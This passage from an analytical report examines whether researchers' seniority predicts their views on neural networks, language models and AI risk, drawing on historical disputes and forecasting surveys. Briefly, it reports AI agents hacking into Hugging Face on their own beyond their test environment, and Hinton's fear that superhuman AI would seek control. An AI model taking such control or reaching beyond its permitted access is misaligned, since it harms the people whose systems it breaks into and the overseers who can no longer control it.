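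The survey therefore suggests that willingness to join an unpopular field varies more between individuals than between career stages. But it covers only people who were still publishing on neural networks in 1988 or 1989. It excludes anyone who joined in 1968 and gave up in 1975, for example, and leaving such people out helps to make the pioneers look persistent. The pioneers were also recalling decisions made years earlier, after their choice had turned out well, and may have remembered purer motives than they had.

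Students may also have made up a larger share of the pioneers because older pioneers had left. Rappa and Debackere raise this possibility, since the graduates had started about ten years later in life. About 66 of the 95 academic pioneers began as students and 29 as graduates. If students had made up only 54% of the original group, it would have included about 56 graduates, and nearly half of them would have had to leave while every student stayed. Retirement alone probably did not remove that many, because a person who began at 34 in 1975 was only 49 when the survey went out. Some may have moved to other subjects.

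If the difference is real, it conflicts with Messeri's finding that established geologists, who had less to lose than their juniors, were the first to accept continental drift. Rappa and Debackere argue that students can take risks because they have no reputation to lose and because their supervisors have to find the money. But the two studies measured different things, since a student choosing a thesis topic does not have to give up an earlier position in public.

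Their later paper, *Youth and Scientific Innovation* (1992), quotes Kuhn's remark that the people who invent new paradigms are almost always "very young or very new to the field". Rappa and Debackere contrast this with the view that age itself matters less than things that tend to come with it, such as professional standing and loyalty to a school of thought. The 1990 survey can't show how much age or these other factors affect resistance to new ideas, because it did not include the symbolic researchers who stayed away from neural networks.

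### The ages of the opponents

The leading opponents in the first dispute were almost the same age. Minsky was born in 1927, and Rosenblatt and Papert in 1928. Minsky and Rosenblatt attended the Bronx High School of Science together. John McCarthy and Allen Newell, two other founders of symbolic AI, were also born in 1927, according to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*. Neither age nor training cohort can explain why they disagreed.

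The one early death among them also had the opposite effect to what Planck described. Rosenblatt drowned in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday. Neural networks, which eventually succeeded, lost their best-known advocate, while their main critics lived to see them return.

Researchers' ages were more mixed in the 1980s, but still did not correspond to their opinions. Among the critics of connectionism, Fodor and Pylyshyn were older than the leading connectionists. Pinker, born in 1954, was younger than Rumelhart, Hinton and McClelland, and Prince was about the same age as Hinton.

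Minsky and Papert correctly described the limits of single-layer networks, and were right that success on toy problems did not show that larger networks would work. Rosenblatt and Block were right that deeper networks could overcome those limits, but they had neither the training method nor the computers to show it. The image-recognition successes of the 2010s made their claim hard to deny.

Both camps had reasons to be biased, so an observer in 1970 could not have chosen between them by allowing for bias. Minsky and Papert were Rosenblatt's rivals and had a funding motive, and Rosenblatt had invested his career in perceptrons. An observer who ignored everyone's opinions and looked only at the theorems and the machines' results would probably still have bet against neural networks.

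## Who changed position over deep learning and large language models

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) explains that networks with many layers needed too much computing to be practical, and that rival methods called kernel machines often did about as well with far less. Backpropagation also worked badly in deep networks. At each layer, it multiplies the error signal by the network's weights and by a factor of at most 0.25. If the weights are around 1, ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size, so the lowest layers learn almost nothing.

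In 2006 Hinton and colleagues made deep networks easier to train by first training them one layer at a time. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun had kept neural network research going when it had little support, partly with Canadian funding. Most of the AI field adopted their approach within a few years of 2012. Some researchers dropped their old methods, and many others joined the field already trained in the new one.

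### How vision, speech and language researchers switched

The change in computer vision began with a 2012 contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. A neural network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton got 15.3% wrong, while the second-best entry got 26.2% wrong. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they described the opposition they had faced. They wrote that most vision researchers had believed people needed to design vision systems by hand, and that a leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

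Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, a sceptic who received his PhD in 1985, tells much the same story as the winners. He recalled telling Hinton before 2012 that vision researchers would want results on the realistic images they used themselves. When the results came, people still doubted that the method would work for harder tasks, such as finding every object in a picture. Malik's group tested this in 2013, when Ross Girshick, Malik and colleagues adapted the network to find objects and beat the previous best result on a standard test by more than 30%. Roy Davies, another veteran, told Computer Vision News (2018) that neural networks had been "a sort of underground movement" before they far exceeded people's expectations.

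By 2014 almost every team in the photograph contest used neural networks. Two years is too short for many people to have retired, so much of this change must have come from people switching, although doubters could also have stopped entering. The speed fits Barondes's suggestion that opinion changes quickly when decisive experiments are easy, because both sides accepted the test and anyone with a graphics card could repeat it.

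Some researchers adopted deep learning without accepting its supporters' larger claims. Alan Yuille, a vision researcher since the 1980s, used deep networks, but he and Chenxi Liu argued in 2018 that these networks could not cope with the enormous number of ways objects combine in real scenes.

Speech researchers could switch to neural networks and still use most of what they had learned over decades. Their systems used one component to follow the sequence of sounds and another to score how well each slice of audio matched each sound. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported that replacing only the scoring component with a deep network cut errors on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% of words to 18.5%.

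Language researchers were slower to adopt deep learning and remained more divided over it. Christopher Manning, a linguist by training, had co-written a standard textbook on the older statistical methods in 1999 and took up neural networks around 2010. In 2015 he compared their arrival at the main language conferences to a tsunami, but noted that they had so far improved language processing less than speech recognition or computer vision.

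Emily Bender, who is eight years younger than Manning, remained sceptical. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because nothing in its training connects the words to the world. Noam Chomsky, then 94, argued with two colleagues in 2023 that language models reveal nothing about human language, because they learn languages no human could acquire just as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models on scrambled versions of English, and found that the models learned them less readily than ordinary English. Chomsky fits the stereotype of the old sceptic, but age does not explain the difference between Bender and Manning, because the sceptic is the younger of the two.

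### What the publication counts add

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in science*, found 260,459 publications from 1990 to 2018 that used at least one of 30 neural-network terms. The number grew by about 10% a year around 2005. Growth slowed around 2010, then rose to about 20% a year by 2018. In 2018 these publications made up 2.6% of all papers in technology but only 0.3% in the life sciences, where their share was growing fastest. The proportion of life-science papers on neural networks that appeared in journals also classed as computer science fell from about 70% in 1990 to about 20% in 2018, so biologists and doctors were increasingly using the method as a normal part of their own fields.

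These figures count papers, so they cannot show whether the people writing them had changed their minds. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) has the same limitation. It compares how often scientists cited research from the two traditions, using 106,278 publications with connectionist terms such as "deep learning" and 65,522 with symbolic terms such as "expert system". In a separate analysis, Cardon and colleagues took the 100 authors most cited in papers on artificial intelligence and linked those who were often cited together. These authors formed two tight clusters. If the two traditions had largely separate literatures, connectionism could have overtaken symbolic AI without many people switching from one to the other. But the search terms are crude, since an engineer who used a small neural network to predict electricity demand counts as a connectionist, whatever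 the engineer thought about intelligence.

In *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023) identified 23,918 scientists outside computer science who published a first paper using AI or machine learning. These scientists had been publishing for 11 years on average, and half for at least nine. Many therefore added AI to their methods in mid-career, though only a little over half used it again.

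Junior colleagues seem to have helped scientists adopt AI. Bianchini and colleagues compared papers that the same scientists published in the same year, some with AI and some without. The AI papers averaged 1.41 first-time authors, compared with 1.19 for the others. Scientists who had worked with more newcomers were also more likely to adopt AI than otherwise similar scientists. Bianchini and colleagues think young researchers bring skills their seniors lack. If so, a new generation can change what older scientists do as well as outnumber them.

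Bianchini and colleagues matched each scientist who adopted AI with a non-adopter who had started publishing in the same field and year, so their study can't show whether older scientists were less willing to adopt it. They note that their adopters were mostly early- or mid-career, but so are most scientists.

Newcomers must have mattered a lot in AI. Attendance at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, rose from under 2,000 in 2012 to about 13,000 in 2019. Even if the first 2,000 people had all rejected deep learning for good, 85% of attendees would have accepted it if the 11,000 newcomers did. Persuasion probably explains much of the shift to deep learning in vision and speech during the first two or three years, while the field's growth probably explains much of deep learning's later dominance across AI.

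### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that AI researchers had made the same mistake for 70 years by building their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but it later held the systems back, and they were overtaken by methods that could use ever more computing, mainly search and learning.

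Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion by searching through huge numbers of positions. Sutton wrote that researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess "were not good losers" and dismissed the result as brute force. He partly blamed "psychological commitments" to one approach or the other, which is close to what this report calls paradigm attachment.

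But the essay also contains a less psychological explanation. Sutton accepted that building in knowledge always helps in the short term, and that computing grows cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. A researcher with a three-year grant could therefore sensibly choose the method that would lose in the long run.

Some of the examples also relied on human knowledge. The chess computer evaluated each position using about 8,000 features that its designers had chosen with help from grandmasters. People designed the structure of vision networks to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image. Rodney Brooks made a similar objection within days, arguing that human ingenuity had moved into the design of networks rather than disappeared. And Sutton chose contests that general methods had already won, so his examples don't show how often relying on more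 computing fails.

### Three objections to relying on language models

Sutton disagreed with the common reading of "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for making language models bigger. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen. In Sutton's view, the model has no goal in the world, so it has no way to learn whether what it said was right, and it does not go on learning while people use it. Sutton regarded these models as another case of relying on human knowledge, and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

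Patel suggested that imitating people could be a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this might work in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to become locked into it. He was thus accusing researchers in the young field of language models of the same attachment they usually attribute to older critics.

Sutton acted on this view in July 2026 by leaving the company Keen to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He still sees some value in language models, and puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In a July interview, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he was reported to be somewhat disappointed by the past eight years and to expect learning from experience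 to be as widely accepted as language models within another eight.

Gary Marcus's objection comes from a different tradition. Marcus studied under Steven Pinker, who had attacked the past-tense network in the 1980s, and has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. Bianchini and colleagues quote Marcus's 2018 description of deep learning as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns". He thinks such a technique fails on cases unlike its training examples, and proposes a hybrid in which networks recognise patterns and a symbolic component handles rules, variables and step-by-step reasoning. In 2026 he still doubted that current methods would lead to trustworthy AI.

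It is hard to say whether events have supported the hybrid view, because the two sides define a hybrid differently. Many language models now write a short program to do a calculation and then run it. Marcus counts this as a hybrid because the program is symbolic. A supporter of scaling can answer that the network learned to write the program and nobody built the rules in. Both sides can claim the same success unless they agree beforehand on what counts as a hybrid.

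LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts the consequences of actions. In his 2022 proposal, one network turns the system's observations into a compact description that leaves out unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves. A second network predicts how that description would change after a given action. The system uses these predictions to compare possible actions and chooses the one with the best predicted result.

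LeCun supports this by comparing a child with a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is roughly the amount of text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. One objection is that successive moments of sight are almost identical, so the byte count greatly overstates the new information the child receives. LeCun replies that a system can learn only from data with this kind of regularity.

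LeCun left Meta after 12 years to found a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes the plan. In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study of a small model that they say represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*). The study is some evidence for LeCun's approach, but the result depends on how one measures a good representation, and LeCun's company depends on the answer. The studies of researcher allegiance in psychotherapy suggest waiting for someone else to replicate the result.

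Critics of language models differ in their views and backgrounds. Sutton counts LeCun's company as an ally in learning from experience, but told a conference in Shanghai that it is a mistake to build world models as low-level simulators of physics. Sutton thinks a proper model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" (胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). Sutton and LeCun are both senior connectionists, while Marcus comes from the opposite tradition, so a common training does not explain their shared doubt about language models.

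### Predictions that events have overtaken

Some of their claims were specific enough to check. One of LeCun's, from 2023, came with a formula. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. LeCun concluded that the approach was doomed. The algebra is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Models now check their work, run tests and go back to correct mistakes, so the probability of success need not fall this way as answers get longer.

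| Claim | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: however large it is, a model trained only on text will never learn that a phone on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Overtaken by 2023, when chatbots answered the question correctly |
| LeCun, 2023: accumulating errors doom language models on long answers | Overtaken in programming and mathematics |
| Marcus, 2022: in 2029 AI will still be unable to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Largely overtaken, since AI systems now do this for research-level proofs |
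| Marcus, 2022: in 2029 AI will still be unable to write more than 10,000 lines of code reliably without bugs | Overtaken on length, but not on freedom from bugs |
| Marcus, 2022: in 2029 AI will still be unable to work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Not yet contradicted |
| LeCun, 2025: the current kind of language model will last another three to five years | Open until 2028 to 2030 |
| Sutton, July 2026: current AI models cannot discover new knowledge by themselves | Already wrong when Sutton said it |

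The last claim comes from a speech reported by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板*. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 matrices in 48 steps, beating a method from 1969 that took 49. AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Many of these systems learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, the kind of learning Sutton recommends. Sutton can therefore still defend the claim that imitating people is not enough, but not the claim about current models.

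LeCun was wrong to predict that text alone would never be enough to learn the fact about the phone. He could also say that a correct answer does not show understanding, especially after people had discussed the example online.

The claims that have failed mostly concern text, code and mathematics, while those that survive mostly concern the physical world. LeCun's own emphasis has also shifted toward the physical world. In October 2026 he said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, but pointed out that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours (IT之家 (2026), in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). A critic could call this moving the goalposts. It could also be a sensible revision, since LeCun gave up claims only where the evidence against them was strong.

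Enthusiasts have made bad predictions too. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train and employ them.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on risk

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and LeCun had worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher. If a shared paradigm determined researchers' views on risk, these three should agree.

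Hinton changed position in early 2023, at 75. He had been trying to design computers that worked more like the brain and used less power, and came to think that digital computers had a decisive advantage. A thousand copies of a network can each learn from different data and then combine the changes to their weights, so every copy gains what the others have learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which is far slower. Hinton was also struck that language models knew much more than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He thought backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's.

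Hinton had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, but he came to think it might take 5 to 20. He feared that AI systems smarter than people would seek control because control helps with almost any goal, and he knew of few cases in which a less intelligent being controlled a more intelligent one.

Hinton had criticized his own work before. At 69, he called the standard approach to computer vision, which he had helped establish, "just wrong" (HITB's *Google’s AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks*). His proposed replacement did not catch on, so researchers who are willing to change their minds late in life do not necessarily change them for the better.

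Bengio, who was 59, gave similar reasons. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but after using ChatGPT he put it at 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. He argued that a system could do great harm if it pursued badly specified goals, or if somebody deliberately gave it harmful ones. He wrote that he had met these arguments years earlier and had not taken them seriously enough, partly, he thought, because people want to feel good about their work. This is a rare first-hand report of something like paradigm attachment, from someone who believed he had overcome it.

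LeCun replied in 2023 that these fears projected human nature onto machines. He argued that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species, and that intelligence alone does not produce that desire. He also said that current systems understood less about the world than a cat, and that engineers would make later ones safe step by step, as they had with jet engines. His point about domination does not fully answer Hinton, who argued that a system could seek control simply because control would make its goal easier to reach. Their underlying disagreement is over whether engineers can set goals and limits reliably enough before the systems become dangerous.

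LeCun's view had not changed by October 2026, when he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with AI agents were "totally preventable". In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun blamed the leaky test environment and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". The incident does little to settle the dispute, because someone who shares Hinton's fears could accept LeCun's explanation and be more worried by it. Much of what they fear is an agent that does great damage while following instructions.

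LeCun's low estimate of current systems helps to explain his lack of concern, but a low estimate and a lack of concern do not always go together. Sutton expects AI to surpass people eventually and has argued that they should accept, and even welcome, being succeeded by it.

### Hofstadter's reversal

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter came from outside connectionism. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated, wrongly, that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. He spent decades writing programs that made analogies, using neither standard symbolic rules nor deep learning. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that the language model GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

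A year later, at 78, Hofstadter said in an interview that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines that rivalled human thought were very far off, perhaps hundreds of years, and now feared that they would soon leave humanity behind. According to his former student Melanie Mitchell, he was already afraid in 2014, when he told researchers at Google he was terrified that human creativity might prove easy to imitate. In 2023 he mainly changed his view of how soon machines would rival human thought.

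Hofstadter is a better test of paradigm attachment than Hinton or Bengio because he came to give credit to a method he had criticised for years. Hinton and Bengio were giving more credit to their own method when they raised their estimates of what neural networks could do, though they also came to regret some of their life's work. Mitchell, who is younger than Hofstadter and trained under him, remained sceptical. In a public debate in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against Bengio that AI was not an existential threat.

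### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

These reversals rule out the strong form of Planck's principle, in which older scientists do not change their minds. They also show that people with the same training can reach opposite views on risk. But they cannot show how often senior researchers change position, because journalists are much more likely to report a reversal than a steady opinion.

Suppose 20 of 200 senior researchers change their minds about risk. Journalists interview 16 of those 20, but only 9 of the 180 who did not change. Readers then hear from 25 senior researchers, 16 of whom changed their minds, so the share who changed appears to be 64% when it is 10%.

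The cases also lack a comparison group. Hinton's reversal made news around the world, but a doctoral student's change of position in the same month would probably have gone unreported, so news coverage cannot show whether students changed their minds more often than professors. The famous cases are not independent of one another either, since Hinton and Bengio have worked closely for decades and each knew what the other thought.

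## Large forecasting surveys and the seniority of respondents

Surveys include researchers whose opinions would never have made the news, so they avoid the main problem with famous cases. Since 2016, overlapping teams have run four large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys recorded forecasts and risk estimates along with measures of career stage, so they are the most direct test of whether senior researchers see AI differently from junior ones.

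### Four surveys and two ways of asking

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which was sent in 2016 to researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of authors from the same conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the surveys of 2022 and 2023.

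| Survey | Who received it | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524, of which 289 gave a usable HLMI forecast | 20% |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at NeurIPS, ICML, three other conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |

Three of the surveys used the usual definition of HLMI, which covers every task. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave new respondents a definition that is easier for machines to meet, requiring them to outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

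Each team randomly assigned respondents to one of two wordings. In 2023, people who got the fixed-years wording gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. People who got the fixed-probabilities wording estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers and found when it crossed 50%. To get a forecast for a group, Grace and colleagues averaged its members' curves and found when the average crossed 50%.

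The type of curve they used always reaches 100% eventually, so it represents the view that HLMI is far away better than the view that it may never come. In 2023 Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years. The method handles the most sceptical answers worst, which is a drawback for a study of scepticism.

### Seniority and the date of HLMI

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues jointly estimated how forecasts varied with seniority (years since starting a PhD), citation count, gender, region of undergraduate study and question wording. They modelled the logarithm of the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, so the exponential of a coefficient gives the ratio between forecasts.

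The coefficient for seniority was 0.097, so each additional unit of seniority was associated with a forecast about 10% longer (exp(0.097) ≈ 1.10). But the standard error was 0.131, so the 95% range was 0.097 ± 1.96 × 0.131, or −0.16 to 0.35. This means that effects from roughly 15% shorter to 42% longer fit the data reasonably well. If a researcher of average seniority expected HLMI in 40 years, an otherwise similar person one unit more senior might typically expect it in anywhere from 34 to 57 years.

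Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority did not predict forecasts. That fairly describes what they could detect, but they did not show that the effect was small. They standardised seniority but do not say whether the unit is one standard deviation or two. Their figures for years in the field suggest a standard deviation of about eight years. If the unit is one standard deviation, the range for a researcher 24 years more senior runs from 38% shorter to almost three times as long. If it is two, the range is 21% shorter to 70% longer. Either way, the 2016 survey alone does not rule out veterans being considerably more sceptical than newcomers.

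The method could also have missed a small group of extreme sceptics. Grace and colleagues used a robust regression, which gives less weight to answers far from the rest. This is sensible when a few people give answers of thousands of years. But if one in twenty senior researchers thought HLMI was a thousand years off and most of the others agreed with their juniors, the regression would give those sceptics' answers little weight.

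In 2019 the estimate had the opposite sign. Zhang and colleagues used years since the undergraduate degree as a proxy for age and found a coefficient of −0.089, with a standard error of 0.077. The coefficient is almost certainly per standard deviation, which was between six and seven years in this sample. Given how widely the forecasts varied, the standard error should have been about 0.1 for an estimate per standard deviation and about 0.015 for an estimate per year, and 0.077 is much closer to the first. An estimate per year would also mean that someone 20 years older had a forecast 83% shorter, which would be very surprising. On the more likely reading, each standard deviation went with a forecast 9% shorter, with a 95% range from 21% shorter to 6% longer.

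The relationship between citation count and forecasts also reversed, with more-cited researchers giving slightly shorter forecasts in 2016 and slightly longer ones in 2019, though neither difference was statistically significant. If career stage strongly affected forecasts, years of experience and citation count should both have correlated with them, and in the same direction in both surveys.

Combining the two surveys' seniority estimates, weighted by their precision and taking the 2016 unit as one standard deviation, gives forecasts 4% shorter for each standard deviation of seniority, with a 95% range of 16% shorter to 9% longer. Over three standard deviations, or roughly 20 to 25 years of career, the range becomes 40% shorter to 31% longer. This calculation is rough because the surveys defined both seniority and HLMI differently, but it makes it unlikely that the typical veteran's date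 for HLMI is twice as far away as the typical newcomer's.

Grace and colleagues divided respondents to the 2023 survey into four groups by time in the field and plotted each group's forecast. They did the same with citation count and found no significant effect of either. Although 1,714 people had forecast HLMI, the comparison by time in the field included only 208, probably because Grace and colleagues had looked up the careers of a random sample of 369 respondents. They published no estimate of the size of the effect. If forecasts varied as much as in 2019, an effect in a sample of 208 would have to be about 25% per standard deviation to be significant. The 2023 comparison therefore adds less evidence than the size of the survey suggests.

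A single survey cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of birth year, so even a precise estimate of zero would not fully settle the question of causes. If people became more sceptical with age, but earlier cohorts had always been less sceptical by the same amount, the two effects would cancel and the survey would show no difference. There is no particular reason to expect them to cancel exactly, but the surveys are still better evidence against the claim that senior AI researchers are more sceptical than against the claim that researchers become more sceptical with age.

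### Seniority and the risk of an extremely bad outcome

The surveys also covered risk. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent in 2023 gave the worst outcome 5%.

Grace and colleagues reported the share of each group that gave this outcome at least a 5% chance, which was 57.8% among all participants. They measured career length in two ways, both shown in the table.

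| Length of time before the 2023 survey | In current field at least this long | Started PhD at least this long ago |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 54.4% | 58.8% |
| 10 years | 51.4% | 58.5% |
| 20 years | 48.0% | 54.7% |

The first column falls steadily, as one would expect if younger researchers worry more about AI. The table understates the contrast between newcomers and veterans because its groups overlap, with everyone who has 20 years in the field also counted in the 10-year and 5-year groups. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If half of the participants had at least five years in their field, about 61% of the other half must have given the worst outcome a probability of at least 5% for the overall figure to be 57.8%. The gap between this less experienced half and the 20-year veterans would then be about 13 percentage points.

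The second column hardly changes until the last row, where it is only three points below the average. Someone who started a PhD in 2003 and stayed in the same field counts as a 20-year veteran in both columns, while someone who started in 2003 but changed field in 2019 counts as one only in the second. The difference between the columns therefore suggests that staying in one field may matter more than having a long career. *The Longevity of Innovation* found something similar for originality. However, people who change fields may have been more inclined to worry from the start, or they may have moved into AI because it worried them.

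The share was higher than the overall figure of 57.8% among people with at least 100 citations (62.3%) and those with at least 1,000 (59.0%). Among those with at least 10,000, it was slightly lower, at 56.3%.

Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority had little effect on this opinion. That is about right, although a ten-point fall is not negligible. They did not publish the number of people in each group, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to chance. If 100 respondents had 20 years in the field, the 95% range around 48% would be about 38% to 58%, which just includes the overall figure. With 400 such respondents, it would be 43% to 53%, which excludes it.

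The 5% threshold also makes small disagreements look larger. It is exactly the median answer, and someone who says 4% counts as unworried while someone who says 5% counts as worried. If many veterans gave slightly lower numbers than their juniors, the share counted as worried could fall by ten points even though the typical estimate had barely changed. The threshold also hides differences among people who give high estimates, because answers of 6% and 60% count the same.

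Region may also explain part of the fall. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about the probability of human extinction or a similar loss of control over humanity's future, the median answer was 10% among people who had been undergraduates in Asia and 5% among those from North America or Europe. If newcomers to the field were more likely than veterans to have studied in Asia, they would appear more worried even if career stage had no effect. The published table does not control for region.

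Even if the whole difference is real and due to career stage, career stage is a poor predictor of an individual researcher's estimate. Nearly half of the people with 20 or more years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so guessing from that experience whether a researcher's estimate was above or below 5% would be barely more accurate than tossing a coin.

### Region and wording matter more

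The surveys did find characteristics that predicted forecasts. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia collectively forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The median was 28 years for China and 76 years for the United States. Many of the Asian graduates were by then studying or working elsewhere, so the gap does not simply reflect where they lived. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents as a group.

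The next table compares these effects with those of seniority, using the full statistical models from 2016 and 2019. It shows the coefficients as percentages, with 95% ranges in brackets. The 2019 figure for seniority differs slightly from the one above because the full model includes more characteristics.

| Characteristic | Change in years to HLMI, 2016 | Change in years to HLMI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
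| One unit more seniority | 10% longer (15% shorter to 42% longer) | 7% shorter (21% shorter to 11% longer) |
| One unit more citations, on a log scale | 10% shorter (30% shorter to 17% longer) | 9% longer (13% shorter to 36% longer) |
| Fixed-probabilities wording | 29% shorter (49% to 1% shorter) | 43% shorter (61% to 17% shorter) |
| Undergraduate study in Asia, compared with North America | 65% shorter (77% to 47% shorter) | 39% shorter (61% to 4% shorter) |

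Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites their significant results to add that none of them survives a correction for multiple comparisons. The correction is necessary because testing many characteristics makes a lucky hit likely. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5% standard, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. The effects of wording and region are nevertheless credible, because both had already appeared in 2016 and both appeared again in 2023. (The text of *Forecasting AI Progress* gives larger figures for 2019, 57% for wording and 49% for region, apparently because it treats the coefficients themselves as percentages.)

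The regional difference varied by question. In 2016, North American and Asian graduates almost agreed on when AI would be able to do a truck driver's job, at 10.6 and 10.2 years, but they gave 169 and 104 years for the automation of every human job. This partly fits the idea, drawn from Barondes's condition, that groups should differ most where nobody can check the answer soon. However, the forecasts for retail sales jobs were 20 and 10 years, a large relative gap for a fairly near event.

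No one has a good explanation for the effect of region. Culture, differences in what the question means across languages, and differences in who leaves to study abroad are all possible causes. Respondents' undergraduate region predicted their forecasts far better than their seniority did. Yet commentators who explain away a researcher's view of AI mention the researcher's age much more often than the continent where they went to university.

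Wording had a similarly large effect. In 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI was 34 years among people given the fixed-years wording and 17 among those given the fixed-probabilities wording. The wordings were assigned at random, so the difference can't be due to respondents' careers. An even larger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every job only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

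Risk estimates can be just as unstable. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers may be less affected by wording, since they are used to working with probabilities.

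These effects make individual answers a poor guide to anyone's settled opinion. If the same person might have said 17 or 34 years depending on how the question was asked, a gap of a few years between a junior and a senior researcher need not be due to their careers. This noise also makes real differences harder to detect, which is another reason to read "no significant effect" as "no large effect".

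### Two tables that disagree about prior thought

How much respondents had already thought about the subject may also influence their answers. Grace and colleagues asked about this and published the 2023 results in two tables that contradict each other. In the summary below, the first two rows come from one table and the last two from the other.

| | Had thought little about it | Had thought a lot about it |
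|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, their median must be above 10%, but it is 5% in the last row. Likewise, if only 41% gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance, the median can't be 15%.

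The 71% also fits badly with the overall results. About 1,030 respondents (38%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and the two groups in the table would account for about 1,000 of them. Only about 3% of the remaining 970 or so respondents, who had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount, could then have done the same. This is implausible, since the figures for the groups on either side are 34% and 71%.

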